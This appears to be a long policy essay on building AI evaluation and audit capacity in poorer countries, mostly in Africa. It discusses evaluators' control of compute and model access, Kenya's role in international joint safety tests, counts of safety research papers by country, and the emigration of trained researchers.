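Suppose a development bank lent Malawi money for a system to select households for welfare payments, and required an independent audit within a year. The government would probably hire a foreign firm. The firm might do a good audit, and the households would benefit if the government acted on it. But Malawi would have no more auditors than before unless the contract also required the firm to train some.

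Eticas's history gives some reason for doubt. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say they wanted to build consistent audit capacity in these regions but had to rely on scattered funding and their own limited resources. They name no local audit firm that grew out of their ten years of projects. This is consistent with their view that demand has to be regular, but it does not show that regular demand would have been enough.

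The government might instead hire the lowest bidder. A local consultancy with no statistician could produce a report that satisfied the bank's lawyers, much as Gujarat's auditors satisfied the letter of the court's order. If the bank insisted on real expertise, the consultancy might hire away one of the few machine-learning lecturers, just as a safety group might. If nobody suitable bid, the bank would have to choose between delaying the payments and waiving the condition, and waiving it once would make it harder to enforce the next time.

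These problems are more serious if the missing skills take a long time to learn. A good undergraduate statistics course can teach enough about base rates and small samples for someone to notice the weakness in the Laura finding, and the published GIZ guide covers much of the procedure for a light assessment. So a few years of reliable contracts might well be enough to draw capable Malawian graduates into auditing systems in use. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes much longer to learn, and a contract for that would probably go to an established laboratory abroad. AI Safety South Africa could accept its assignments from the British institute because it already had a team.

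The funder in Malawi could therefore begin with audits and build training into the contracts. It might commit to three audits a year for five years, choose the auditors itself and publish every report. A foreign firm would lead the first few, with the two engineers and a local statistician doing part of the analysis. The Malawian team would then lead, and the foreign firm would recheck a random sample of its work. If the team still could not lead an audit after two years of steady contracts, the funder would have good evidence that the country lacked trained people rather than customers, and could move the remaining money to the lecturers' statistics courses.

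## The case for giving evaluators control of compute and model access

Suppose the Malawian team learns to lead audits and also runs the Chichewa phishing test on a commercial model, using free credits from the model's developer. Six months later the developer releases a new version. The team knows how to repeat the test, but its credits have expired and it has had no reply to its application for more. Further training would not solve this, and a new client would solve it only if it also paid for the access.

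Adan and colleagues call the wider problem a control gap. They argue that evaluators in poorer countries often supply labour, data and ideas for a test while another institution sets the rules, runs the models and decides whether to hold a second one. A funder who agreed would ask who holds the account, the chips and the right to publish before asking how many people to train.

### Four questions about an evaluation

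Adan and colleagues describe an evaluator's position in terms of power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers infrastructure authority and design authority, and they divide design authority into content authority and framework authority. An institution with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages. One with framework authority decides what counts as harm, how to score the answers and how to analyse the scores. For example, an institution with only content authority can write a question about mobile-money fraud but cannot decide what counts as a wrong answer.

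Access covers who may apply for compute and models, how long they can use them, whether they can renew, and whether evaluators run the model themselves or only read output that someone else has produced. Adequacy depends on both technical quality and local relevance. A large, repeatable and carefully scored test can still give a Malawian clinic little useful information if its questions come from an American exam.

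The technical side of the case relies on the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1. Its minimum conditions on queries, compute, time and analytical freedom apply to one evaluation at a time, by an evaluator who already has access. The last heading, independence, adds whether evaluators can afterwards choose their next target without the provider's approval, publish unfavourable results, test the next release, and probe a model hard without risking their account.

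### Twelve African projects

To see how such arrangements work in practice, Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded every project from public documents, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They don't report how often they disagreed.

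The two kinds of authority can be combined in four arrangements. In one, called extractive collaboration, outsiders hold most or all of both. For example, researchers in Barcelona tested whether a model trained on Spanish fetal ultrasound scans would work in Africa. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. The training, testing and analysis took place in Spain.

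Under dependent innovation, African researchers design the test but run it on resources that someone else controls. Masakhane, an African research community, combined 22 datasets into AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages. Masakhane decided how to test the models, but the computing came from Google Cloud and OpenAI credits, which expire.

Constrained independence means evaluators hold both kinds of authority, at least in part, and mainly lack the money to do more. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It designed the study, ran it on GPUs paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, and released the models. The fourth arrangement, execution without design, appears only in international tests. In 2025, the European Union's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that other institutes had designed.

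Eight of the twelve projects ran models and had an African evaluator whose independence the researchers could rate:

| Project | What it tested | Design authority | What it ran on | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | Safeguards in ten languages | External | Singapore's platform | None |
| Agentic joint test (Kenya's part) | Safety of AI agents | Shared | Singapore's platform | Minimal |
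| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | Developers' online services, with free OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of language task | African | Google and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three kinds of task in 17 languages | African | Five short-term grants and credits | Partial |
| InkubaLM | The team's own small language model | African | Microsoft credits | Partial |
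| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition | African | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | Recognising sentiment in tweets | African | University computers and paid cloud services | High |

Of the other four, one is the ultrasound study and another is an American study of medical models, none of whose authors had an African affiliation. The remaining two, a Kenyan critique of OpenAI's medical benchmark and a review, led from Rwanda, of AI in African universities, ran no models.

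None of the eight evaluations in the table documents all of AEF-1's minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, so the problem is not specific to Africa. Sunbird and SAfriSenti come closest but fall short on funding. The paper's central result is that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence.

### Kenya in the joint tests

African projects might depend on others simply because they are poor. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded what each member of the international network of AI safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests. This gave them 29 records, because nine of the ten members took part in all three tests and the United States missed the last. But the report on the first test names only the three institutes that led it, so seven records don't show what the institute did. In the remaining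 22, institutes ran models 13 times.

Kenya belonged to the network from the start. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. In the first test, in November 2024, the American institute found that a model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Kiswahili, but the report records no African role in the analysis.

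*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) documents Kenya's part in the second test, from February 2025. Singapore's institute put prompts about crime, privacy and similar subjects to two open-weight models in ten languages, and wrote the annotators' guide to labelling the answers. The Kenyan team labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter about them, while Japan and Australia also ran their own tests.

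By July 2025 Kenya was designing tasks for the third exercise, which gave AI agents simulated tools, such as a way to send money or read files, and checked whether they refused harmful requests and completed harmless ones safely. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ten Kenyan fraud tasks with matching tools. Adan and colleagues credit both Kenya and France with new tasks, but the report attributes AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark, to France, and the Kenyan tasks are the only ones on its list written for the exercise. They made up only about 6% of the 156 tasks in each language.

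Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks, and the Kenyan team analysed the Kiswahili results. The larger of the two models behaved safely in 51% of Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one in 20%. The team also noticed failures that these percentages don't show. For example, the larger model agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them, and the smaller one often slipped into English.

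The Kenyan chapter also shows why control might matter. Two other language models served as automated judges, and their judgments differed from the human reviewers' in about two in five Kiswahili cases. The Kenyan team recommended hiring more Kiswahili-speaking reviewers and fine-tuning the judges for the language. Fine-tuning requires compute and a model whose owner allows others to modify it, and no published record shows that the team had the compute.

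Like Kenya, Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. It translated, labelled and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi and worked on the cybersecurity results. Canada could presumably have found the GPUs, so its role may have been a sensible division of labour, and Kenya's may have been too. The coding rules count any participant with neither kind of authority as a case of extractive collaboration, which would include Canada, but that label implies more blame than the records can support.

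Adan and colleagues also point out that the judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the test. They do not claim that one caused the other. The second exercise gives another reason for caution, because its automated judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had helped to lead the exercise and had run its own tests.

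It is unknown whether Kenya will run models in a fourth exercise, and Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by October 2026. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), has turned to the science of evaluation. Its member UK AISI reports that it has completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators. This guidance may well help a Kenyan evaluator, but it does not provide the GPUs needed to run models.

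### What the cases can establish

Adan and colleagues find that design authority never brought more than partial independence, but this result is largely a consequence of their coding rules. They rate independence as partial when a team controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, and as high when the team also controls execution. A team that designs a test and runs it on a company's credits therefore scores "partial" whatever happens. Adan and colleagues concede that their definitions build in some of the link between infrastructure and independence. They say that the cases add the result about design, but the coding rules made that result almost inevitable too.

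Another rule, which affects the top of the scale, counts a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot take it back at will during the grant. Provider credits count as partial control at best. The distinction is reasonable because the Hewlett Foundation has no speech-recognition product to protect. But a foundation can decline to renew a grant when it ends. If grants counted as external, Sunbird would lose its high rating, leaving SAfriSenti, which relied on volunteers, as the only project with one.

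The two highly rated projects also had an easier task. Sunbird evaluated models it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models that it could run on its own machines. Uhura tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude, which nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run without permission. A richer team would have needed the same permission. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect which models each team tested as much as how its funders treated it.

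A better test is whether evaluators who depend on a provider go easier on it. The twelve cases contain no sign of this, and all four teams that used providers' credits published independently. That is mildly reassuring, but documents would not reveal a test that a team decided not to run. Stronger evidence that dependence distorts findings comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. The Gujarat study concerns smoke and waste water, but it measured the distortion, which the AI study does not.

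The records are also incomplete. "Not documented" means only that a report does not mention something, and reports probably describe their leaders' work most fully. Of six evaluations that African researchers designed and ran, four depended on credits or services that a provider could withdraw. Despite the gaps in the evidence, a funder can still conclude that the problem is common, but not how much harm it does.

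### How much compute is enough

These projects often used little compute. Sunbird's study used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost about $200 even at $10 an hour, a generous guess at the rental price. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals were held back by lacking the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, rather than by hardware. The documents can't show whether anyone in Malawi could have done the analysis, or whether anyone asked. But a donated GPU would plainly not have been enough, so this case supports the master's programme better than it supports a compute grant.

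The second joint test would also be fairly cheap to repeat. The datasets and testing software are public, and anyone can download the models. One of them, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and fit on one large data-centre GPU. A Kenyan team could repeat the Kiswahili test on this model with an engineer and a rented GPU, without needing anyone's permission.

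Tests of AI agents can be far more demanding. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the institutes gave each model 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. If every attempt reached the limit, one model would use almost 3 billion tokens under one set of conditions, and the institutes repeated the tests under other conditions. Many attempts stopped well short of the limit, but a five-person group still could not run such a test on a laptop.

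Large amounts of compute are becoming available in Africa, mostly for other purposes. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators working on climate, food security and voice technology. That averages about 11,500 hours each, or more than 500 studies the size of Sunbird's. The new cluster in Cape Town may be more useful to evaluators, since the University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* mentions safety research as one reason for expanding its GPU capacity. In Kenya, Michael Michie, who runs EverseTech, told The Standard that compute and cloud capacity were still underfunded.

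A funder can buy an evaluator control of the infrastructure for testing open-weight models fairly cheaply. Money for compute would be better than credits with one company, because the evaluator could change supplier. The funder could also set aside part of the grant for repeating tests when a new version of a model appears. These measures would not give the evaluator access to a closed model's internals.

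### Credits, and the developers' side

Most developers who support outside researchers give them credits. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the programmes that the African projects had used. None offers long-term access that renews automatically, and researchers usually have to apply again when a project ends or a fixed allocation runs out. None of the commercial programmes makes public its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench drew on five sources of support, each with its own application, and the people who knew how to build the benchmark presumably filled in the applications themselves.

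A larger offer came in May 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. The money covers four years of grants, Claude credits and technical support, and the largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. Anthropic says it wants to extend the benefits of AI to areas where markets alone will not. The partners also plan to release datasets and benchmarks as public goods, including benchmarks of how well Anthropic's own models perform in farming.

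Four years is long for a credit programme, and free access to Claude could be valuable to a clinic that cannot pay for it. Public benchmarks would also let others test competing models. But the programme is meant to put AI to use, and it includes no commitment to independent testing. A developer that helps write the benchmark for its own product has some framework authority over the result. A Malawian group that accepts credits under such a programme should get written permission to publish Claude's failures and to keep the test data when the credits end.

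Developers have reasons for keeping control. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) reports that many providers hesitate to give deep access because it is in tension with the security of a closed model. The weights of a frontier model are valuable and could be dangerous if stolen, and a small office in Lilongwe would be a poor place to store them. The paper adds that evaluators need privacy too. A developer that can read every query can learn the questions in a confidential test and train the next model to pass it.

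The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise. It recommends them as a complement to companies' internal assessments, where appropriate. This is a reasonable way for a company to buy expert help, but it lets the company decide when outside scrutiny is appropriate. Adan and colleagues most want to take that decision away from companies.

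A government can use the law to shift control of model access from developers to evaluators. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports stronger rules on AI, reports that draft European rules would entitle the European Commission's evaluators to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its own staff. The developer could host the model securely but could not refuse an inspection. Europe can demand this because the companies want to sell there. Malawi has a much smaller market, so its evaluators would probably gain such access only by joining a European inspection or by acting with many other countries.

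### Standing institutions or project grants

All twelve African projects ran on time-limited resources. Adan and colleagues conclude that funders should support standing institutions with dedicated compute, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Models change after release, so a test from 2025 may be of little use for judging the version people use in 2027. A permanent team can repeat its tests, keep track of which ones gave misleading results, and learn how hospitals or lenders use the systems. When a project closes, its staff take much of this knowledge with them.

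This is a strong argument for core funding when a test will need to be repeated, but a weaker one for one-off research. Sunbird, for example, could answer its question about speech data with a single grant. Core funding can also sustain an organisation that does poor work. The study has no African institution of the recommended kind to compare with the projects, so the claim that such an institution would produce better evaluations rests on reasoning.

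Kenya's institute is closest to the model. Adan and colleagues say it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented compute of its own. The team and mandate may be less settled than they suggest. CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* reports that the national strategy for 2025 to 2030 mentions only the potential development of an AI risk and safety institute. Under a draft policy reported by the news site Techpoint Africa, the institute "will serve" as an independent centre for testing models and tracking incidents. Each of the two exercise reports lists about four Kenyan authors, apparently the same people, which suggests a small team with some continuity.

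Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that AI safety institutes study frontier models and are not designed to examine systems already in use, so better equipment would leave the welfare algorithm and the credit score unexamined. If the Kenyan draft becomes policy, the institute would also partly answer this objection. The draft would require independent audits of high-risk systems, but that doesn't mean the institute would carry them out or that anyone would pay for them. Thiga (2026), who directs information technology at Egerton University in Kenya, reports that most money for AI research there still comes from foreign grants.

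A foreign foundation could provide the core funding instead, but the institution would then last only as long as the grant. Even evaluators close to the frontier companies have this problem. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for outside assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its credits. But if the companies also chose the evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors, they would keep much of the influence that the fund was supposed to remove.

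## Do trained machine-learning researchers take up safety work, and do they stay?

Even a Malawian evaluation team with steady clients, its own GPUs and secure access to models would sometimes lose people. The master's programme could supply replacements, but only if some of its graduates want to do safety work and are still in the country when a job comes up. Economists have estimated what it costs to get a scientist to change subject and how the emigration of skilled people affects poorer countries. The best figures for AI safety are counts of papers rather than of researchers.

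### Papers by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, counts AI articles by the countries where their authors work. Its *AI safety* page lists the ten countries with the most English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and ETO publishes a similar list for AI research as a whole. Nine countries appear on both lists. Dividing each country's safety articles by its total AI articles gives the share of its AI research that concerns safety.

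| Country | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety share | Growth in AI articles | Growth in safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 35% | 66% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 43% | 139% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 43% | 137% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 48% | 119% |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 11% | 109% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% | 70% | 176% |
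| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 14% | 130% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 119% | 365% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 212% | 1,481% |

China, the United States and India publish the most AI articles. The United States has the largest safety share in the table, at about one article in 22, while China and India have the smallest, with India at one in 80. Countries with more AI research therefore tend to publish more safety articles, but they do not devote a larger share of their work to safety. At India's rate, a Malawian department that published 50 AI articles a year would produce about three on safety in five years.

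However, the share of India's AI articles that are about safety is rising quickly. If its safety articles and its AI articles each grew at a steady rate, the share rose from about 0.4% in 2019 to 2% in 2024, while the American share rose from about 4% to 5%. This is encouraging for defenders of broad funding, because India developed machine-learning expertise before it had many safety organisations. But we can't tell from these counts whether Indian researchers turned to safety on their own or because someone paid them to.

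Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria are outside the top ten, so each published fewer than Japan's 931 safety articles. That upper limit is too high to help estimate their safety shares. ETO's *Documentation* describes free safety labels for OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and a funder could use them to calculate the missing figures.

### What counts as a safety paper

ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, this includes bias, alignment with human values, robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and explainability (whether people can understand why it gave an answer). An Indian paper that explains the decisions of a tumour classifier might therefore count, although few people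 would call its author a safety researcher.

The definition also leaves out some work that safety funders pay for. Public policy research is less likely to qualify, so the ILINA paper on highly capable AI might not count. Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning doesn't qualify.

ETO uses a machine-learning model to apply the definition. Its staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules for spotting safety articles and kept those whose positive labels were correct at least 74% of the time. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained the final model on that set. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the model sometimes produces false positives and all the counts are estimates. An error of a few hundred articles would not change the gap between India and the United States, but it could easily reorder countries with similar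 shares.

India's low share may also reflect where its researchers publish. A study by Change Engine, an Indian start-up accelerator, found that India contributed only 1.4% of papers at the ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2023, according to The Wire, while ETO credits it with about 10% of all AI articles. Safety research has grown especially fast at the leading conferences. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of them, and found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Researchers who regularly attend these conferences are more likely to notice the subject, roughly as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict. If so, India may need more research at the frontier of the field as well as more safety funding.

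Emigration distorts the figures too. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses a related ETO dataset, counts authors under the country of the institution where they worked at publication, not the country they came from. A graduate from Chennai who studies deceptive models at Berkeley therefore counts toward the American total. The table may understate how often Indian-trained researchers take up safety work, by missing those who do it abroad.

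### From translation to truthfulness

Masakhane, the African research community behind AfroBench, is the best-documented case of general expertise turning into safety work. In 2018, African institutions accounted for only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major conferences on natural language processing, according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). Masakhane started a year later at the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. According to *Masakhane* (2020), the founders wanted to improve machine translation for African languages, build a community of researchers, and learn how scattered volunteers could do research together; safety was not among their aims.

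The community set no entry requirements. Someone might join because they spoke Yoruba, learn to clean data and end up training a model. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that more than 400 participants from over 20 countries had produced 46 translation benchmarks, most from English into one of 39 African languages. Microsoft's *Illusion of Inclusion* (2025), a talk that draws on a survey of about 1,900 papers, shows that research on African languages rose sharply from 2019 and attributes the rise to communities such as Masakhane.

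Its members later helped to build Uhura, a pair of tests in six African languages that appeared in December 2024. Both are human translations of existing English benchmarks. The first asks multiple-choice science questions. The second, a safety test adapted from TruthfulQA, checks whether a model answers truthfully on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. The translators had trouble with highly technical terms, and the team wrote up ways of dealing with them. Commercial models such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude did much better than open models such as Llama and Gemma, and the models generally did better in English than in the African languages. The open models' weaker results matter to a clinic in Lilongwe, because those are the models it could run without paying a developer.

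Moving into safety work was a small step for Masakhane's members, because they already knew how to find native speakers, translate difficult text and measure how well a model handled it, and others had already written the safety questions in English. Those questions come from TruthfulQA, which concentrates on misconceptions common among English speakers, and this limits what the test can find. It would probably not include a false belief about malaria that circulates only in Hausa.

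Uhura supports the argument for broad funding, since general skills came first and safety work followed about five years later. But Masakhane is a volunteer community, so the example supports small grants to such communities at least as much as it supports a master's programme. It also doesn't show what share of members moved into safety work. Hundreds of people joined Masakhane, and most of its well-known projects measure how well models perform, not how safe they are.

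A more recent benchmark came from Zindi, the data-science community whose members mostly work without GPUs. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, supported a contest in which participants tried to make language models misbehave in African languages and in mixtures of languages. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks. About a tenth of these passed checks on validity and quality, leaving 4,216 tests from 307 people.

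The contest suggests that a general machine-learning community can produce safety tests quickly when someone sets the task. This gives some support to both broad capacity-building and targeted funding, because the contestants had general skills but the contest was about safety. However, entering a contest is a much smaller commitment than changing careers, and the 320 participants may well have returned to other work, such as predicting crop yields.

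Without such a task, African researchers have little reason to choose safety. Brookings notes that AI funding in Africa goes mainly to health, farming and education, and expects this to continue. Its essay suggests that safety researchers apply for some of this money by showing how unsafe models could damage the projects it funds. For example, a group could offer to test a tutoring system for false answers before a ministry puts it in schools. This would avoid the expense of moving researchers away from their current subjects.

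### The price of changing subject

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it would take to persuade a scientist to change research direction. He used data on targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH lets many scientists propose their own subjects, but each targeted call sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

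Myers combined the amount of money in each funding call, the similarity between the call's objectives and the scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, he measured similarity by the wording that a scientist's published abstracts shared with the call. If scientists are just as willing to apply for $3 million on a distant subject as for $2 million on a familiar one, with the same chance of winning, then the extra distance must put them off about as much as the extra $1 million attracts them. Scientists also consider how many rivals will apply, and Myers's model allows for that.

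Myers found that similarity had much more influence than the size of the call on whether scientists applied, as a chart from the American Economic Association shows. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would want to expect roughly $4 million before changing their research by 30%, which is a common amount of change in his data. NIH awards much less than this under all of its usual grants. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year.

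The funder still gets some research for these sums. Myers finds that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them.

He also studied how winning affected scientists' later work, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but had different chances of success because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. This separates the effect of the money from the effect of being a better scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their work moved closer to the objectives of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

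The dollar figures are a poor guide to costs in Malawi. An American biomedical scientist runs an expensive laboratory and can usually apply for money in their existing field. A lecturer in Lilongwe has few other grants to apply for, and can move from crop-disease classifiers to model evaluation without buying new equipment. A few thousand dollars and a lighter teaching load might be enough to persuade them to switch. Redirecting students should cost even less, because they have no established subject to give up.

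The distance between a call's subject and researchers' current work probably matters here too, which favours calls close to what people already do. A grant to test medical translation would suit Masakhane's members better than one to study deception in frontier models. NIH can also choose from thousands of scientists, some of whom already work near the subject of any call. If only eight people in Malawi can do the engineering, there may be none who work near the subject, and the funder would have to pay for a bigger change of research area. It also couldn't count on a call to attract more productive people, because the same eight would apply to every call.

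The fading effect suggests that short grants may not keep researchers in safety work. A machine-learning lecturer with a two-year safety grant might write several good papers, then gradually return to research on crop diseases. Myers points out that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratory. In a small country, a grant for this purpose could pay for a lecturer to spend a year learning evaluation methods before anyone expected results.

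### Emigration

Even a lecturer who switches to safety work may then take a job in London. Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, reviewed research on skilled emigration and found very high rates in some groups. One-third of doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated. 91% of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates and 62% of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology live abroad. The financial incentive is clear, since top academic achievers from five countries earned between $35,000 and $79,000 a year more after they moved.

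The review nevertheless argues that emigration often leaves a country with more skilled people than it would otherwise have had. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there, and 113,775 people in the Philippines gained nursing licences. Many of those newly licensed would have become nurses anyway, but a study that used sudden changes in the number of visas to isolate their effect found nine newly licensed nurses for each additional nurse who left. The chance of a job in America persuaded many people to train, and most of them never went. A similar change in visas for Indian computer workers increased the number of people in India with computer skills.

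For this to happen, colleges must be able to take more students. In the Philippines, private colleges opened new nursing courses, but a Malawian master's programme with 20 places and no spare lecturers could not expand in the same way. Better prospects abroad might attract stronger applicants, but if half the graduates left, the country would keep ten a year instead of 20.

Emigrants can also help from abroad, mostly by sending money home. Remittances pay for schooling and medical care, which is a strong reason not to regard emigration as a failure. But they do much less for a funder who wants AI tested, because they support relatives and don't fund work such as auditing a credit-scoring tool in Blantyre.

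Researchers who go abroad do more for research at home if they return. When a US-trained African scientist came home, colleagues who had never left published 12% more, because they gained knowledge and contacts from the returnee. Former Fulbright fellows, whom the American scholarship requires to go home, had 90% more citations in their home countries than a comparison group. An engineer who returned to Malawi after three years at an evaluation company might therefore do more for the safety group than if they had stayed abroad.

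The evidence on collaboration from abroad is mixed. Chinese scholars who had worked abroad had 7.3% more collaborators than those who had not. But when researchers from new European Union members moved to richer ones, collaborations between their home countries and the rest of the world fell. How much a colleague abroad can do depends on the work. A Malawian engineer in London could run the Chichewa phishing test and discuss the results with reviewers in Blantyre every week, but could not easily interview market traders or argue with a lender about its records.

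The losses are largest soon after people leave. When workers with degrees left the new member states for other European countries, productivity at home fell by 6%, though the effect disappeared over time as firms adjusted. A small safety group may not have as long to adjust as an economy does. If a five-person group loses its two engineers, it may miss its next contract and close.

Batista and colleagues caution that most of the research concerns large middle-income countries such as India, the Philippines and Mexico. Poorer countries have fewer places to train and fewer good local investments for remittances. India could therefore probably lose many machine-learning graduates without serious harm, but it is much less certain that Malawi could.

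Studies of doctors provide some evidence from poorer countries. A study of 53 African countries found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home or worsen infant mortality. In Nigeria, infant mortality fell when the government randomly assigned new doctors to rural areas. Doctors had been scarce there mainly because few wanted to live in remote places, not because they had gone abroad. Similarly, an AI graduate could stay in Malawi but spend a whole career at a bank instead of working on safety.

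### Where graduates work

The closest thing to career data for an African machine-learning programme comes from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of five postgraduate centres. Its African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) reports that it accepts 6% of applicants and that 91% of its students graduate. Winnie Nakiyingi, who works at AIMS, reports in a 2024 article for the European Mathematical Society's magazine that 81% of AMMI graduates had moved into jobs by December 2022, a higher rate than for the institute's other master's degrees.

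Nakiyingi gives locations only for AIMS alumni as a whole, most of whom studied mathematics. The European Mathematical Society article puts 78% of those with jobs in Africa. This looks much better than the figure for Ethiopians with doctorates, but it leaves out alumni who were still studying, about 35% of the total. Since 88% were either working or studying, roughly 53 in every 100 had jobs, and about 41 of those worked in Africa. Depending on where the 35 students were, between 41 and 76 of every 100 alumni were working or studying in Africa.

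A funder in one small country could not rely on even the higher figure, because it counts graduates who stay anywhere in Africa. A Malawian graduate who works in Johannesburg is included, but is no more available to a regulator in Lilongwe than one who works in Paris. The figures also come from the institute itself and do not show how many graduates work on safety. AIMS lists university teaching, research, and information technology as its alumni's main areas of employment.

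Data on South Asian and Latin American programmes are even scarcer. The figure for Indian entrance exams covers 100 exceptional teenagers, few of whom may have studied machine learning. The review by Batista and colleagues includes Mexico, but mostly for evidence on migrants in general. Neither the review nor the AIMS figures can show how many machine-learning graduates from São Paulo or Dhaka work in their home countries.

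People who hire AI specialists in Africa mostly say that specialists are leaving. GSMA's *The Africa AI Language Model Project* warns that emigration to Europe and the Gulf is "hollowing out senior expertise", although it names only a dozen organisations as respondents to its survey. If senior people are the ones leaving, counts of graduates will understate the damage, because a new group needs supervisors more than beginners.

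Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, told iAfrica that many South African organisations push the best people abroad by importing technology instead of buying it locally. Marivate co-founded a company that builds African language models, so he would benefit from more local buying. But Kenya's technology minister also attributed the brain drain to low demand, according to Business Today Kenya's *AI Revolution Sparks a New Wave of Brain-Drain in Africa*. If they are right, the regular audit contracts that Galdon Clavell and Magaard want would help to keep people as well as train them.

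### Which kind of training loses more people

Nobody appears to have compared emigration among people with general machine-learning training and people with safety training. Neither the Coefficient Giving survey nor Araujo's anecdotes can show whether one group emigrates more than the other.

Safety programmes may lose more graduates to other countries than general machine-learning programmes do, because most safety employers are abroad. General machine-learning graduates can more easily find a job at home, though seldom one in safety.

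An invented example shows why the emigration rate alone would be a poor guide. A master's programme trains 50 people, of whom three take up safety work and one of those three emigrates. A safety fellowship trains ten people, of whom six take up safety work and four of those six emigrate. The fellowship has lost two-thirds of its safety researchers and the master's programme only a third, but each still has two working in the country. The funder would then have to compare the programmes' costs and decide how much it values the fellowship's four safety researchers abroad and the 47 machine-learning graduates doing other work.

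Programmes could collect real figures without much difficulty. AIMS already knows which of its employed alumni work in Africa, so it could ask them which country they are in and whether they test or audit AI systems. Safety fellowships could ask the same questions every year for five years, long enough to see whether the effect fades as it did for NIH's scientists. Programmes would also have to count the people who stop replying, since engineers who have moved abroad may have little reason to answer.

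## What capacity programmes in health, agriculture and science have achieved

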